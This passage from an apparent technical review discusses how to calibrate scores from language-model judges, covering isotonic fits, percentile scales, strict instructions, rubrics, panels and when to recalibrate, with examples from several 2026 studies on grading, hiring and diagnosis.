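An isotonic fit can also hide real differences, as it may have done in a study at a South African hospital. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), three models scored diagnoses against those of specialist panels, and their scores were about a point lower than the specialists' on a five-point scale. Isotonic fits to 330 specialist scores removed the offset, but they also narrowed the gap between the best AI system and the hospital's own ward doctors from 0.85 to 0.44 points. Bassett and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the fact that no score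 can rise above 5. An isotonic fit is also a form of regression, which gives a flatter line than equating does when the models and the specialists disagree about particular cases, so some of the narrowing may come from that disagreement.

The recalibration also changed how dangerous the ward's diagnoses appeared. Before it, 22% scored below 2, the study's cut-off for serious risk. Afterwards, fewer than 2% scored below a new cut-off of 2.5. It would be better to set the new cut-off so that the share of diagnoses below it matches the share the specialists scored as seriously unsafe.

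### Rating several cases together

Another approach is to change how the judge assigns scores. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini rates people better when it is shown several at once or told how the ratings should be distributed.

They first asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On an ordinary scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), about 60% got a 3, almost nobody got a 1, and the average was 3.41. Managers' ratings of their staff show much the same pattern.

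A second scale defined 5 as the best 20% of these executives, 4 as the next 20%, and so on. The correct average is therefore 3, so leniency can be measured without human ratings. GPT-5-mini averaged 3.57 and gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1, the score for the bottom 20%. Rating five executives at a time widened the spread but raised the average to about 3.68, and still only 0.8% got a 1.

For the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 job applications, each at one of five quality levels drawn at random. It then rated them in separate sessions without access to the intended levels. The ratings in this table for a middle-level application come from Rilke and Sliwka's regressions.

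| Scale | Applications per prompt | Rating of a level-3 application | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Percentile | 1 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 5 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

When the model rated applications in groups of five on the percentile scale, about 20% received each rating, as intended. But these ratings were no more accurate than those from groups of five on the ordinary scale. Grouping improved the individual ratings, while the percentile scale mainly improved their distribution. The same model wrote and rated the applications, so real ones may be harder to rate.

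The third study had an objective standard. Crowd workers had typed the text shown in 100 hard-to-read images, and the raters had to estimate each worker's success rate from only ten of the images. They also knew that the average for all workers was 42.5%. GPT-5-mini's estimates closely followed

20.2 + 0.525 × (success rate on the ten images)

A worker who scored 30% on the ten images got an estimate of 36%, and one who scored 90% got 67%. These estimates are close to the best possible predictions, even though they look like range compression, because a very high or low score on so few images is partly luck. With no bonus at stake, human raters' errors were on average about 9 points larger than the model's. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, people gave ratings almost 10 points higher and the difference in error grew to about 13 points, while the model's ratings didn't change.

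GPT-5-mini also rated these workers on the two five-level scales. On the ordinary scale, it gave 56.5% of them the middle rating, even though it had been given the average and spread of the results. On the percentile scale, its ratings were no longer lenient or crowded in the middle, even though it rated each worker separately. To avoid these errors, the model seems to need both facts about performance and a definition of each rating.

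### What a forced distribution destroys

A target distribution is correct only if the group has that distribution. Suppose 15 of 20 applicants deserve a 4 or a 5. If the judge has to give each of the five ratings to four people, only eight can get a 4 or a 5, and at least seven strong applicants get a 3 or lower. The average is 3 every year, so the ratings can't show whether the applicants have improved. The pass rate is also fixed before anyone reads an application.

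A quota works worse in small groups. If applications are randomly put into groups of five, one from the top fifth has a 59% chance of being grouped with at least one other from the top fifth. If only one application per group could get a score of 5, many applicants who deserved a 5 would not get it. Rilke and Sliwka avoided this by asking the model to compare each application with all applications for the job, not just those in its group.

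Equipercentile matching has the same weakness if the human scores describe a different group. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a test of language models' personality traits, converts a judge's scores to percentiles, then replaces each percentile with the score at that percentile among 94 people who took a personality questionnaire. If the models were all more agreeable than those people, the conversion would hide it. Moving a cut-off so that it flags a fixed share of patients fails in the same way when illness becomes more common.

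### Does the range of the scale matter?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues found that people and models agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale. The intraclass correlation, in the form that falls when one panel scores consistently higher than the other, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The average gap between the human and model panels was 11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the range, respectively. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available scores doesn't explain the result.

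The best scale depended on the task. It was 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for open-ended answers, though each task had only 25 items. The human raters also agreed least with each other on 0–10, so the models may not be the only cause of the weaker agreement between models and humans on that scale. Li and colleagues don't report signed errors, so the study doesn't show whether a 0–5 scale makes judges less lenient or less harsh. Sato and colleagues found that changing the range helped more than adjusting the temperature or the score probabilities, but that the best range varied by model.

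### Stricter instructions and fuller rubrics

Telling a lenient judge to be strict can work, but the same instruction can make a fair judge less accurate. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two university exams that pairs of human graders had marked. Their strict instruction was to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for work that doesn't run correctly.

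On a computer-vision exam marked out of 35, the strict instruction made all 17 open-weight models worse. Fourteen ended up with an average error of at least 8 marks, about three times the difference between two human graders, and three of these gave almost everyone zero. On a machine-learning exam, where 15 of the models had over-marked under a neutral instruction, ten of the 17 became worse and seven improved. The more a model had over-marked, the more the strict instruction tended to help.

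A lenient instruction was just as unpredictable. Without it, GPT-5.4 marked the computer-vision exam 4.45 points too low, and adding it cut the average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction raised the average error from 4.30 to 8.30 and made the marks almost 8 points too high. Instructions of this kind in effect shift the marks by an unknown amount. The words "harsh" and "fair" mattered much less than the rules about credit. Of three models tested more closely, the ban on partial credit alone made two stop grading.

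Changing other parts of the prompt can reverse the direction of the error. Without the reference solution, Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking the computer-vision exam 1.78 points too low to marking it 3.30 points too high.

More detailed rubrics have mixed effects. Kucia and colleagues tested five models with the full rubric and with only the scale and the names of the criteria. When the models gave one overall mark from 1 to 6, the full rubric made all five less harsh. Llama 3.1 70B's offset shrank from −0.39 to −0.05, and GPT-OSS 120B's from −1.47 to −0.68. But on a dataset with three criteria per essay, the full rubric made all five harsher. Models were often harshest on grammar and similar criteria, so each criterion may need its own correction.

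There is less evidence on scoring each criterion in a separate call. In Sunkavalli's audit, separate calls reduced halo, the tendency of an essay's marks on different criteria to move together, but marks can be less closely related and still all be too low. Worked examples have changed signed errors in triage, where showing GPT-4o 40 past cases from the same hospital brought its over- and under-triage closer to equal.

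### Mixed panels

A panel's offset is the average of its members' offsets, so a mixed panel helps only if some judges are lenient and others harsh. The panel in the South African study had one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it was still a point too strict. All 11 of Sunkavalli's judges were harsh on the English essays, so averaging their scores would leave the marks too low by 19% of the range.

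A panel of models can still rank items well. In the hospital study, the models' average scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. The comparison is rough because the second panel re-scored only 30 cases. Recalibrating the models' average therefore makes more sense than expecting their individual offsets to cancel out.

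### Errors that recalibration can't remove

If a judge ranks a weak essay above a strong one, none of the five rules will reverse them. The correlation limits how much a linear map can achieve. Even with the best line, the typical error is

√(1 − correlation²) × standard deviation of the human scores

If model and human scores correlate at 0.5, the root-mean-square error left after the best linear correction is 87% of the error from giving every item the average human score. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 44%. In Lin's depression study, two raters still disagreed on 18% of participants after Lin made them flag equal numbers.

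Changing the ranking requires new information or a different judge. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that first combines a judge's scores on several criteria, using weights fitted to human scores, then adjusts the results to match the distribution of human scores. The first step can reorder essays if the judge's scores on some criteria predict human marks better than its scores on others. Habibullah and colleagues retrained five small models on about 3,900 graded answers. On both exams, the retrained models agreed with the human graders at least about as well as another human grader. The harsh instructions had raised some of the original models' errors by up to 20 marks, but they changed the retrained models' average error by at most 0.32.

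### When to recalibrate again

A new model version needs a new calibration set. In Sunkavalli's audit, the correction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have left its successor's marks on the Portuguese essays 133 points too low.

A correction that works with one prompt can introduce an error when the rubric changes. With Kucia and colleagues' short prompt, GPT-OSS 120B's scores were 1.47 points too low. Adding 1.47 points to its scores with the full rubric would make them 0.79 points too high.

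A new kind of work or a new group of people is also a reason to recalibrate. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had judges state the probability that an answer was right, in eight areas from mathematics to summarization. Corrections fitted in one area and used in another did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for corrections fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new area. The new-area corrections also used a simpler formula, which may account for part of the difference.

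A new source of text, such as transcripts made by software, needs the same check. The old cut-offs still worked fairly well in Lin's second set of interviews, but nobody could have known this from the new ratings alone. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee accurate probabilities on new material using only old labels and unlabelled new scores, so someone has to score at least a few of the new items by hand.
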